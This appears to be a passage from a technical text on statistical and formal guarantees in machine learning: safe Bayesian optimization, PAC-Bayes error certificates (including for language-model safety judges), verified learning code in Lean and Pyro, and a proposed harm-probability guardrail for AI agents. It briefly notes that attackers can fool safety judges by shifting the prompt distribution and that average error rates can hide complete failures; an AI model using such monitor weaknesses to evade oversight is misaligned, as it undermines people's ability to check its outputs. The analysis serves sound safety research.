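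Measurements alone can't give an upper bound on the norm, because many functions fit any finite set of data and the one with the smallest norm gives only a lower bound. The true function could have a narrow dip between two tested settings, which would raise its norm without affecting the data. Even a rough estimate needs trials, and those trials must already be safe. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently derive a numerical bound on the norm from realistic engineering knowledge, except in trivial cases.

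### A limit on the slope

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It needs an upper bound L on how fast f can change and an upper bound E on the size of the measurement error. After measuring y at one setting, it treats any setting at distance d as safe if

$$y - E - L\,d \ge h.$$

The true value at the tested setting is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most Ld over a distance d, so the value at that distance is at least y − E − Ld. In the earlier example, with y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 2 and a limit of 0, this proves that every setting within 0.45 of the tested one is safe. Using β = 2 allowed about the same distance, but this result is certain rather than highly probable if the bounds E and L are correct.

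The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next. A bad kernel or a bad β can waste trials but cannot make them unsafe, so the user can adjust both freely. However, SafeOpt's proof that it eventually finds a nearly optimal setting no longer applies. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can get stuck in unusual cases, though they did not see this in their experiments. They also developed a version that does not need a grid and tested it with up to ten parameters.

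In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that engineers can derive a slope limit from physics or detailed simulations. Such a limit is much easier to discuss than a norm, but it can still be wrong. If the slope in the example could reach 3 instead of 2, a setting 0.45 away could have a true value of −0.45. Their experiments did not test this risk, because they calculated L from the true function and added 10%. The bound E also excludes normally distributed noise, which has no maximum size. Berkenkamp and colleagues had dropped the Lipschitz constant from SafeOpt because they found it hard to choose, and warned that a wrong value could lead to unsafe trials.

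### Estimating the norm, or assuming it

Other researchers try to estimate B. *PACSBO* (2024) does so from data gathered during the run. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) replaces the known bound with an estimate that exceeds the true norm with high probability, and uses this to prove safety. It needs no separate Lipschitz constant, because a bound on the norm already limits how fast the function can change. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) develops another estimate and, in an example with 50 data points, checks the resulting error bound on a fine grid. All these estimates must assume something about the untested settings, because the data alone cannot rule out a narrow dip.

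Much recent work relaxes other assumptions but still takes the norm bound as given. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) extends the method to several machines, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) allows many kinds of noise. Both require a known norm or a bound on it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same assumption about the dynamics of an unknown system, and notes that no policy can be certified as safe without some structural assumption.

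The scope of the guarantee also varies. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) proves safety for each trial separately. A 1% risk per trial could add up to as much as 30% over 30 trials, so a user who needs the whole run to be safe must choose a much smaller risk for each trial.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), a review, says that the theoretical bounds are often conservative and depend on the right norm bound and kernel. Safety also depends heavily on the kernel's adjustable numbers, such as the length-scale, and the review cites a 2019 report of unsafe trials caused by wrong values. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed these numbers before the first flight, because refitting them during the run to data the program had selected could invalidate the confidence band. The review considers a Lipschitz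 bound an alternative, but says one is not trivial to find in practice.

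## PAC-Bayes error certificates, from digit classifiers to language-model judges

A PAC-Bayes certificate is an upper bound on a trained predictor's average error on new data. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the learning-theory term for a guarantee that holds with high probability and up to a small error. The main assumption is that the training examples and the new examples are independent draws from one source. The safety guarantee for tuning a machine requires much more, because it depends on a norm bound that nobody knows how to find. Calculating a certificate involves a prior, but a bad prior only makes the certificate weaker, not false.

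### The theorem and its proof

Suppose every hypothesis h has a loss between 0 and 1 on each example. In classification, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let L(h) be the average loss on new data and L̂(h) the average loss on n training examples. Before seeing the data, the analyst chooses a prior P over the hypotheses and a positive number t. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, start from a classical version of the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data, every distribution Q over the hypotheses satisfies

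$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[\hat L] + \frac{t}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{t}.$$

(Their printed formula has t² in the middle term, but the proof gives t.) Researchers call Q the posterior, although it need not come from Bayes' rule. The proof has four steps:

1. Take one fixed hypothesis. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random quantities, shows that exp(t(L − L̂)), averaged over all possible data sets, is at most exp(t²/8n).
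2. Average this quantity over the prior as well. Since the prior does not depend on the data, the order of the two averages doesn't matter, and the same limit holds.
3. A non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ or more with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the prior average of exp(t(L − L̂)) on the actual data is at most exp(t²/8n)/δ.
4. Change from P to Q. For any function f and any distribution Q, the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) over P. Setting f = t(L − L̂) and dividing by t gives the theorem.

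The inequality in step 4 holds for all Q at once, so the learner can choose Q after seeing the data and by any method. The proof requires the prior P to be fixed in advance, because the averages in step 2 cannot be swapped if P was chosen using the same data.

For example, suppose an engineer tries 1,000 classifiers on 10,000 labelled examples and picks the one with the fewest errors. Under a uniform prior, putting all of Q on one classifier gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, state a version of the theorem that needs no t, which they credit to David McAllester and Andreas Maurer:

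$$\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \le \mathbb{E}_Q[\hat L] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

At 95% confidence, this adds 2.8 percentage points to the classifier's error on the 10,000 examples. If the engineer's prior had given that classifier a probability of only one in a million, it would add 3.3 points. With that worse guess, the bound would be half a point looser but still valid.

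### From the bound to the ELBO

When t is fixed, the only part of the first bound that depends on Q is the average training loss plus KL(Q‖P)/t. If the loss is log-loss, multiplying this part by t gives

$$-\frac{t}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_Q[\log p(y_i \mid \theta)] + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The distribution that minimises this expression is proportional to p(θ)p(y | θ)^(t/n), a tempered posterior with learning rate t/n. At t = n, it is the ordinary posterior and the expression is the negative ELBO. Variational inference therefore minimises a PAC-Bayes bound over its chosen family of distributions. Pascal Germain and co-authors drew this connection in 2016. It gives a reason to use the posterior that doesn't depend on the prior or likelihood being true.

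The reason is weaker than it looks, because the theorem requires a loss with an upper limit and log-loss has none. An analyst has to cap the loss or make a further assumption. Bazinet and colleagues smoothed their networks' probabilities so that the log-loss with ten classes could not exceed 9.21 nats. For losses between 0 and C, the middle term of the first bound is tC²/8n. At t = n this is 10.6 nats, more than the largest possible loss. A sharper version of the theorem, given below, gives a tighter bound, but at a learning rate of 1 the bound is still about 0.88 or more when the average training loss is 0.1. So the ordinary posterior minimises a valid bound, though often a loose one.

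### Why networks were difficult

The learned distribution over a large network's weights is usually very far from any prior chosen in advance. With 60,000 examples, a KL divergence of 100,000 nats between the two adds 91 percentage points to the bound on the error rate.

Some of this distance depends on how the weights are scaled rather than on what the network computes. The tiny network from earlier sections multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Suppose both weights have standard normal priors, and Q gives each a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The KL divergence is then 4.6 nats. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but raises the divergence to 54 nats. Rouchouse and colleagues looked for the rescaling that minimizes the divergence in ReLU networks. This typically cut the divergence to about a quarter and halved the bound, which was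 enough to make some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous bound for a neural network trained on handwritten digits. Their bound applied to a stochastic network, which draws new weights from a distribution Q for every prediction. They adjusted Q to make the bound small.

Later researchers compressed networks instead. Sanae Lotfi and co-authors used compression to obtain bounds for language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA 2, as Than and Phan (2025) recount in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*. The certificates cover only the compressed models, and a tight bound for a compressed model may tell us little about the original's error.

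### A prior made of description lengths

A compression bound puts all of Q on a single network h, so the KL divergence is −ln P(h). The prior gives each network a probability of about 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the network's codeword under some fixed code. If no codeword is the beginning of another, these probabilities add up to at most 1, as a prior's must. Each bit of the codeword then adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence.

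The prior fixes in advance the penalty each network adds to the bound. The bound holds whether or not networks with short descriptions are more likely to be right. It is tight if a network with a short description fits the data well, and vacuous if only networks with long descriptions do.

A language model can also serve as the code. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) treated the prompt for a hate-speech classifier as the hypothesis and used a language model's probability for the prompt as the prior. Given a sentence describing the task, the model assigned the prompt "Is this hate speech?" a negative log probability of 17.4 nats. The prompt's error bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence, compared with a test error of 11.2%. A longer prompt, optimised for accuracy alone, had a negative log probability of 83.3 nats and an error bound above 100%.

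### Certifying safety judges

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) apply description lengths to safety judges. A safety judge is a language model that classifies a user's prompt, another model's response, or both as safe or unsafe. Developers use judges to decide whether to block a response or send it to a person. They often adapt an existing judge to their own rules with a limited number of labelled examples.

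The study used five judges, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. There were four benchmarks:

- Egida has 792 training examples. They consist of attempts to get harmful answers from ten open-weight models, with the models' responses. Five people labelled each response, and the majority decided.
- OpenAI Moderation has 1,344 prompts, without responses.
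- Aegis has 28,984 conversations with a Mistral model.
- BeaverTails has 300,567 responses from Alpaca, an early chatbot.

The usual way to adapt a judge is LoRA, the low-rank method described earlier. Its adapters are small compared with the judge, but describing them takes far too many bits for this kind of bound. On BeaverTails, they took 0.8 million to 28 million bits, or about 1.8 to 65 nats per training example.

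The smallest adapters in the study have a single trainable number per layer, which controls the strength of a fixed random change to the layer's weights. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard has 32 layers, so its adapter has 32 numbers. Lamb and colleagues round each number to −s, 0 or s, which takes 2 bits, or 64 bits in all. In an earlier design, every layer had its own 16-bit scale s, which added 512 bits. The new variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total to 80 bits.

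The procedure for a certificate is as follows:

1. Train the adapter in the usual way on all the labelled examples.
2. Round its numbers and compress the result, without losing anything further.
3. Count the bits, including a few that record the random seed and the chosen settings.
4. Measure the compressed judge's error on the same examples and compute the bound.

The billions of frozen weights do not loosen the certificate, because they were fixed before anyone used the examples. This reasoning holds only if the original judge was not trained on the same examples. It could have been, since all four benchmarks are public, and Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of any overlap. If there was overlap, the training error would be too low and the certificate would be invalid.

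### Working through the formula

The bound on the true error R, given a training error R̂ and a failure probability β, is

$$R \le \inf_{\lambda>0}\; \frac{1-\exp\left(-\dfrac{\lambda \hat R + K}{n}\right)}{1-e^{-\lambda/n}}, \qquad K = b\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2n}}{\beta},$$

where b is the number of bits in the complete description. The number λ plays the part of t, but the theorem covers all values of λ together, so the analyst can pick the best one after seeing the data.

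The result is the largest error rate p for which the KL divergence from a coin with bias R̂ to one with bias p is at most K/n.

Suppose an 80-bit adapter has a training error of 10% and β is 0.05. Encoding the description's length, so that a program reading it can detect where it ends, takes another 11 bits. The total is 91 bits, or 63.1 nats. With 792 examples, the last term of K is 6.7, so K is 69.8, K/n is 0.088, and the bound is 26.9%. With 28,984 examples, K is almost the same, but K/n falls to 0.0025 and the bound to 12.2%.

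### What the judges' certificates guarantee

Lamb and colleagues computed certificates for 40 cases, covering five judges, four benchmarks and two kinds of loss. LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in every case, and ordinary LoRA's certificates were all vacuous. The table shows the error rates, with ranges across the five judges. The figures for ordinary LoRA come from the settings with the lowest test error, which makes it look slightly better than it should.

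| Benchmark | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | Ordinary LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the error certificates fell from 100% with ordinary LoRA to between 16.9% and 22.6% with the compressed judges, and each of these lower certificates was within 2 percentage points of the judge's test error. The compressed judges made between 2.1 and 6.7 more errors per hundred examples than ordinary LoRA did.

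The loss of accuracy was sometimes large, although Lamb and colleagues describe it as generally small. The smaller Llama Guard had a test error of 11.8% on Aegis with ordinary LoRA and 28.2% with LoRA-GT. A developer who compared only certificates would choose the LoRA-GT judge, which has a guaranteed error bound of 32.2%, over the ordinary LoRA judge, which makes less than half as many mistakes. On Egida, compression nearly doubled the error of two judges, though that test set has only 196 examples.

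The best level of compression depends on the amount of data. On the two small benchmarks, 2 bits per number gave the best certificates on average. On the two large ones, 4 bits were better, because each extra bit adds little to the error bound when there are many examples, while coarse rounding increases the error.

Adapter length mattered more than judge size. Ranking the five kinds of adapter by length ordered their certificates correctly in 39 of the 40 cases. The judges could already recognise unsafe text, and the certificates measure only how much the adapter added, so this result doesn't show that a short adapter can teach a judge something new.

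The second kind of loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label, counted as 0 or 1. It matters when a developer blocks responses above a risk threshold. A judge that always answers "50%" has a Brier score of 0.25. On BeaverTails, the certified scores were between 0.129 and 0.160. On Egida they were all above 0.30, so none of those certificates rules out the judge doing worse than always answering "50%".

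### Setting examples aside

A developer can certify a judge much more simply by setting some labelled examples aside, training on the rest and counting the judge's errors on the held-out examples. The bound needs no prior or description length because it covers a single judge fixed before the test, so K is just ln(1/β). If the judge is wrong on 10% of 792 held-out examples, the same coin calculation gives a bound of 12.8%, less than half the 26.9% for the 80-bit adapter.

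The developer needs new examples for this, which is a drawback if there are only 792 in total. But a test set of 79 examples, a tenth of the data, gives a bound of about 20% when the error rate on them is 10%. Lamb and colleagues compared held-out bounds with PAC-Bayes certificates for real judges. The held-out bounds became tighter once the test set contained about 10% of the data on the two small benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within 3 points of each other.

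A held-out test also works for ordinary LoRA, which makes fewer mistakes and which PAC-Bayes cannot certify at all. Someone who only needs a guarantee for one judge will therefore usually do better with a test set. The PAC-Bayes certificate is most useful when labels are so scarce that holding out a tenth of them would harm training. The certificate also helps explain why a short adapter generalises. The held-out bound doesn't, because it is the same for an 80-bit adapter and a 28-million-bit one with equal test errors.

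Conformal prediction uses held-out examples to produce a set of possible answers instead of an error rate. Suppose there are 99 held-out examples. For each one, the analyst computes a score that is high when the model rates the correct answer as implausible. If a new example comes from the same source, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The set of answers to the new example that score no higher than the 90th smallest held-out score therefore contains the correct one with probability at least 90%.

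That probability is an average over possible held-out sets. For continuous scores, the coverage of the threshold computed from any one set follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, so it has a 6% chance of being below 85%. In 2025, Jake Snell and Thomas Griffiths proposed a Bayesian reading of conformal prediction that gives the user a distribution over the losses to expect instead of only a guarantee about the average.

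### Models that learn from checked answers

A judge gives one answer to each input, but a language model that solves problems generates its answers partly at random. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains these models on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics or code with tests. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extends compression bounds to this kind of training.

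A language model can answer the same prompt correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next, so chance enters through both the choice of prompt and the sampling of the answer. A known sampling method separates these two sources. At every step, the program adds random noise to the score of each possible next word and picks the word with the highest total. With the right noise distribution, this is equivalent to ordinary sampling. Once the noise is fixed, the answer depends only on the prompt and the weights, so the proof for compressed models also applies to pairs of prompts and noise.

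Training a tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning worked poorly, so Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher with a large LoRA adapter, then trained a student with a tiny adapter to imitate it. Only the student's description enters the bound, so the teacher's size doesn't matter. Adding the teacher improved the bounds by 15% on average. The students kept between 84% and 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their adapters were on average nearly 15,000 times more compressible.

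The model was Qwen3.5-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each task had between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training examples. The resulting lower bound on accuracy exceeded the untrained base model's accuracy by 9% to 51% and was within 6% to 11% of the student's own accuracy. Some of the improvement over the base model may come from learning the required format, because the general-knowledge and database tasks rejected answers without it.

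A test set would again give a tighter bound. With 4,096 new problems, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound about 1.9 points below the measured accuracy, and it applies to the teacher as well as the student. Zhu and colleagues use this kind of bound when the problems come from a new domain, where the original certificate no longer applies. This requires labelled problems from that domain.

### Certificates for unmodified networks

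Bazinet and colleagues certify a network by comparing it with a simpler one, without compressing the original. If the original network is wrong on an input, either the simpler network is wrong too or the two disagree. So the original's error is at most the simpler network's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. Measuring that rate requires new inputs but no labels.

A ResNet-18 image classifier had a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10. A PAC-Bayes certificate bounded the error of a simpler network at 14.0%, and adding the disagreement between the two networks gave a bound of 28.1% for the ResNet-18. An older type of bound, based on the size of the weights, exceeded 10²¹%.

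Much of the certificate's strength came from splitting the data. The simpler network first trained on 60% or 70% of the images, and only the remaining images entered the bound. Because the two parts are separate, the prior can legitimately be centred on the network from the first stage. The second stage moved the network only 1.6 nats from where it started, so the certificate is close to an ordinary test on the remaining images.

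The tightest bound, 17.4%, came from training a second network on a random part of the data and testing it on the rest, without using PAC-Bayes. If the roughly 9,000 images used to measure disagreement had kept their labels, a direct test of the original network would have given about 6.6%. The method is therefore useful mainly when labels are expensive. It can also bound how much a change to a model raises its error. For two language models, storing the weights in 4 bits would raise the error by at most about 2 points.

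Than and Phan report bounds between 30% and 56% for 30 unmodified networks trained on ImageNet, using only the training error and a division of the images into 200 regions. Their theorem cannot be correct as stated. With their simplest division, the bound for every network is its training error plus 36.65 percentage points. A lookup table that memorised the training images and guessed on all others would have zero training error and therefore a certificate of 36.65%, but with 1,000 classes its true error would be about 99.9%.

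### An average over one source

A certificate for a judge applies only to examples from the same source, which includes the users' prompts, the model that answers them, its system prompt and its sampling settings. If a developer replaces the answering model, the certificate no longer applies. Lamb and colleagues point out that computing a new one for the same adapter takes only one pass over a labelled sample from the new source. This takes little computing time, but somebody has to label the sample. Attackers also change the source when they discover which prompts fool the judge and send more of them. The Egida benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks, so it doesn't capture this change.

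Even if the source does not change, an average error rate can hide a complete failure on one part of it. If ten models produce equal shares of the responses, a judge with an error rate of 10% could be wrong about every response from one of them. The error rate also counts false alarms and missed unsafe responses equally. If one response in ten is unsafe, a judge that calls every response safe has an error rate of 10%, which is lower than any error rate certified in the table. The correct answers are human labels, so a judge that repeats a mistake the labellers share counts as right.

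The theorem does not limit the probability that any particular decision is wrong. Certifying that errors are extremely rare also takes a great deal of data. To show with 95% confidence that a judge fails on fewer than one in a million responses, a developer would have to test it on about 3 million held-out examples and find no errors. With an 80-bit adapter and no held-out data, the judge would have to make no errors on about 75 million training examples.

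## A variational autoencoder with machine-checked code

A theorem about an algorithm doesn't apply to a program that implements it incorrectly. Coding errors affected two results described earlier: the certified safety probabilities of Bayesian neural networks and the experiments in which those networks seemed to resist attacks. These errors are hard to notice in machine learning because poor results have many other possible causes, such as noisy data or an unsuitable model.

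Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, used proof to find these errors. They wrote a learning system called Certigrad in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, software that combines a programming language, a language for stating theorems, and tools for building proofs that a computer can check.

One of their small examples is the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), a common component of neural networks. Suppose a programmer writes its derivative as 1/(1 + eˣ) and tries to prove that this is correct. Lean works out the true derivative and reduces the claim to

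$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x},$$

which is false for most values of x. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have used. A test at x = 0 would have missed the error, because both sides equal ½ there.

### The autoencoder

A variational autoencoder describes each image by a short list of hidden numbers, z, with a standard normal prior. One network, the decoder, turns z into a probability for each pixel, which gives the likelihood. The exact posterior of z is impractical to compute, so a second network, the encoder, takes an image x and outputs the means and variances of a factorised normal approximation, q(z | x). After training, the encoder gives an approximate posterior for any new image without a new optimisation, which is called amortised inference.

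Training adjusts both networks to maximise the ELBO, which for one image is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image. In the second, a hidden number with mean μ and variance σ² adds ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) to the KL divergence.

Selsam and colleagues motivate their method with a sign error in a formula of this kind. If a programmer writes −μ² instead of μ², a hidden number with μ = 2 and σ = 1 adds −2 nats instead of 2. Training then rewards the encoder for moving the means further from zero. The program still runs, so its user may blame the poor results on the network's design.

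### What the proof covers

The training program needs the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights w, and estimates it from random draws. If X stands for the draws and g for the gradient that Certigrad computes from them, the main theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}[g(w, X)] = \nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{cost}(w, X)].$$

A single estimate can be far off, but the estimates are right on average, a property known as unbiasedness.

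The theorem requires that the model is well formed, that the necessary derivatives and integrals exist, and that the gradient can be moved inside the integrals. Selsam and colleagues initially left out these preconditions and discovered them while working on the proof. They then wrote a program that proves the preconditions for particular models, and used it on the autoencoder.

The proof also exposed two errors in a short piece of code that sped up the gradient calculation. Proofs also showed that two common simplifications leave the expected loss unchanged. One replaces a random estimate of the KL divergence with the exact formula, and the other writes a normal draw as μ + σε, as in black-box variational inference.

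### What Certigrad takes on trust

Certigrad assumes basic facts about real numbers, gradients and integrals as axioms. A single false axiom can make every proof worthless. For example, if x/x = 1 were an axiom even for x = 0, then 0 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1, and any statement can be proved from 0 = 1. The first version of Certigrad had unsound axioms because they omitted the condition that integrals exist. Correcting them added preconditions to the theorem but required no change to the program.

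The proof is about real numbers, but the running program uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and range. For example, the correct derivative of softplus is eˣ/(1 + eˣ). At x = 1,000, eˣ is too large for a standard 64-bit number, so a program that evaluates this formula directly divides infinity by infinity and returns an error value instead of 1. Writing the formula as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) avoids the problem. The two formulas are equal for real numbers, so Certigrad's kind of proof can't rule out the unsafe one.

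Certigrad also relies on Eigen, an unverified matrix library, and on random-number routines that it assumes match their distributions. Selsam and colleagues argue that rounding errors are well understood and that developers could verify the numerical code separately. Dividing the work this way is sensible, but a guarantee about the running program needs both Certigrad's proofs and verified numerical code.

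The proofs add nothing to the running time because Lean checks them once, during development. Selsam and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the MNIST digits and compared it with the same model in TensorFlow. The loss fell at the same rate, and each pass through the data took 7% longer with Certigrad. Both systems ran on two processor cores, so the comparison doesn't show how verified software would perform on the hardware used for large models.

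### When a gradient estimate is valid

Certigrad's preconditions are easy to violate in software that accepts any model a user writes. Pyro is a language for such models, in which the user writes one program for the model and another, called the guide, for the approximating family. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Stochastic Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs*, analysed the most general gradient estimator for this setting, the score estimator. For hidden variables v, data y and a guide with parameters φ, it rests on the identity

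$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\nabla_\phi \log q_\phi(v)\,\log\frac{q_\phi(v)}{p(v,y)}\right].$$

The program averages the expression in brackets over draws from the guide. It never differentiates the model, so the model can contain jumps and branches. Lee and colleagues prove the identity under six conditions, which they say other work rarely states:

1. The guide has zero density wherever the model does.
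2. The guide's density is differentiable in φ.
3. The integral that defines the KL divergence is finite.
4. The KL divergence is continuously differentiable in φ.
5. Moving the gradient inside that integral does not change the result.
6. The same is true of the integral of the guide's density.

The following program breaks the first condition. It uses one measurement, y = 1, to estimate the standard deviation of the noise. The second argument of each normal distribution is its standard deviation.

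```
model:  sigma ~ Uniform(0, 10);
        observe y = 1 from Normal(0, sigma)
guide:  sigma ~ Normal(m, 0.4)
```

The guide can draw a negative sigma. The prior density is zero there, so its logarithm is minus infinity, and the likelihood is undefined because a standard deviation cannot be negative. The ELBO is therefore undefined for every value of m.

Lee and colleagues found this fault in a regression example on Pyro's own website. The example's guide had a standard deviation of 0.05 and started at m = 1, so zero was 20 standard deviations away and the chance of a negative draw was less than one in 10⁸⁸. When they raised the standard deviation to 0.4, the program sometimes crashed. At m = 1, each draw then has a 0.6% chance of being negative, and the chance of at least one negative draw in 100 is 46%.

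Making the guide uniform between 0 and 10 as well satisfies the first condition but violates the third. The log-likelihood contains the term −1/(2σ²), and the average of 1/(2σ²) over a uniform distribution that reaches zero is infinite. The program would still print finite estimates, because it uses a finite number of draws. Its estimate of this average would typically be around 17 with 1,000 draws and around 17,000 with a million. Using a log-normal distribution for sigma in both the model and the guide satisfies both conditions, because it puts very little probability near zero.

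A gradient estimate can be wrong even when the ELBO is finite. In another of their examples, v has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The single observation is 0, and the model gives it a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if v is positive or −2 otherwise. The guide is uniform between φ − 1 and φ + 1. Its density is ½ throughout that interval, so ∇ log q is zero at every draw, which makes every gradient estimate zero. At φ = 3 the true gradient has magnitude 0.12, and the best value of φ is 1. An optimiser that starts at 3 will stay there and appear to have converged.

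The cause is that the density jumps at both ends of the interval, and those ends move with φ. Wagner (2023) proves in *Fast and Correct Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programming* that programs that stop with probability 1 have densities that are differentiable almost everywhere. That is not enough for the score estimator, which fails on the uniform guide even though the guide's density is differentiable everywhere except at those two ends.

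### Checking Pyro programs

Lee and colleagues built a tool that checks, without running the code, whether a Pyro model and its guide have matching supports (the sets of values they can produce). They applied it to eight examples from the Pyro website, some with large neural networks. It verified six, the slowest in about four seconds, and rejected two.

The two rejected programs were the regression and a model of topics in documents. The topic model's guide put all its probability on a single point where the model had a continuous distribution. The program was invalid as variational inference, but it correctly implemented a related algorithm that uses Pyro's optimiser. Whether it had a bug therefore depended on what its author meant it to compute.

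They also tried 39 cases from Pyro's test suite. The tool verified 31 of them, including two that the suite had wrongly labelled as invalid, and crashed on the other eight.

The verification covers only the first of the six conditions. Lee and colleagues designed analyses for the others but did not implement them. The uniform guide for sigma would pass the support check even though its KL divergence is infinite.

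### Inference software that is correct by design

An alternative to checking finished programs is to design a language in which some errors are impossible to write. *Sound Probabilistic Inference via Guide Types* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) describes such a language, in which the model and guide exchange messages as they run. A type records what they exchange, for example "a positive number, then either nothing or a number between 0 and 1". A model and guide with the same type are guaranteed to have the same support, even if they contain branches and recursion. The compiler would reject a normal distribution as the guide for a positive variable, and it infers the types in a few milliseconds. Wang and colleagues call the guarantee for variational inference partial because the types don't cover conditions such as differentiability.

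Lew, Huot and colleagues (2022), in *ADEV*, deal with the gradients. Most machine-learning software uses automatic differentiation, which derives a gradient from the code of a function, but it can give wrong answers for programs that make random choices. In their example, a coin lands heads with probability θ. The loss is 0 on heads and −θ/2 on tails, so the expected loss is −θ(1 − θ)/2, which is lowest at θ = 0.5. Its derivative is

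$$-\frac{1-\theta}{2} + \frac{\theta}{2}.$$

Ordinary automatic differentiation finds the first term, the change in the loss on tails, but misses the second, which arises because a larger θ makes tails less likely. At θ = 0.5 the method gives −0.25 instead of 0, so an optimiser moves past the best value. ADEV includes both terms, and Lew and colleagues prove that its estimates are unbiased under regularity conditions that the software can list for the user. As with Certigrad, the proof ignores floating-point error.

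*Probabilistic Programming with Programmable Variational Inference* (Becker, Lew and colleagues, 2024) extends ADEV to complete variational methods. The user writes the model, the guide and the objective as programs, and the system converts them into a gradient estimator. The paper proves each conversion correct for a simplified language that lacks several features of the actual software. The proof is therefore further from the running code than Certigrad's, but the system supports a much wider range of methods.

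The gradients are unbiased for whatever objective the user's programs define, even if it isn't the intended one. For example, Becker and colleagues note that if a guide contains an observation by mistake, its probabilities may no longer add up to 1, and the "ELBO" may no longer be a lower bound on the evidence.

*Static Factorisation of Probabilistic Programs With User-Labelled Sample Statements and While Loops* (2025) uses a program's dependency structure to reduce noise in variational gradient estimates. *TorchLean* (2026) is a framework for writing, running and verifying neural networks in Lean 4, with optimisers, data loaders and training loops. It can use mathlib, a large shared library of proved mathematics, whereas Selsam and colleagues had to build their own mathematical library.

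Selsam and colleagues report that writing proofs substantially increased their workload. An AI system could do much of this work without anyone having to trust the AI, because Lean's checker accepts only valid proofs. People would still have to read the theorem and the axioms to make sure that the proof establishes what they need.

### What verified code adds

Verified code supports one premise of a reliability argument, that the program computes what the mathematics specifies. The proof covers every input that meets its preconditions, not just the inputs someone has tested. When a system performs badly, developers can also rule out mismatches between the verified code and the mathematics as a cause.

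A correct program can still produce a poor approximation. In an example from Becker and colleagues, the posterior is shaped like a circle, and a mean-field guide trained with correct gradients settles on one edge and misses the rest. Certigrad's theorem covers only the gradient, so the optimiser's convergence needs a separate argument.

The proof also does not cover the data, so it would not reveal the logging fault from the first section that recorded every coin toss twice. Statistical tests of the output, such as simulation-based calibration, are still worth running on verified software because they exercise the floating-point arithmetic and numerical libraries that the proof leaves out.

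## The exploding bandit and bounds on the probability of harm

Verified code can compute a posterior correctly, but developers still have to decide how to use that posterior when one bad action could cause serious harm. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that checks every action of an AI agent beforehand and rejects it if its probability of harm may be too high. They look for an upper bound on this probability that a program could calculate from the posterior, because the true probability depends on which theory of the world is correct, and nobody knows that.

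Harm is an event that either happens or doesn't, and each theory gives it a probability for every situation and proposed action. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to members of a committee who all fit the data, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the right member is in the minority. The committee can instead act on the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, and because one member is right, the true probability cannot be higher. But a large committee nearly always includes someone who predicts disaster, so the guardrail has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the true one.

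### Independent data

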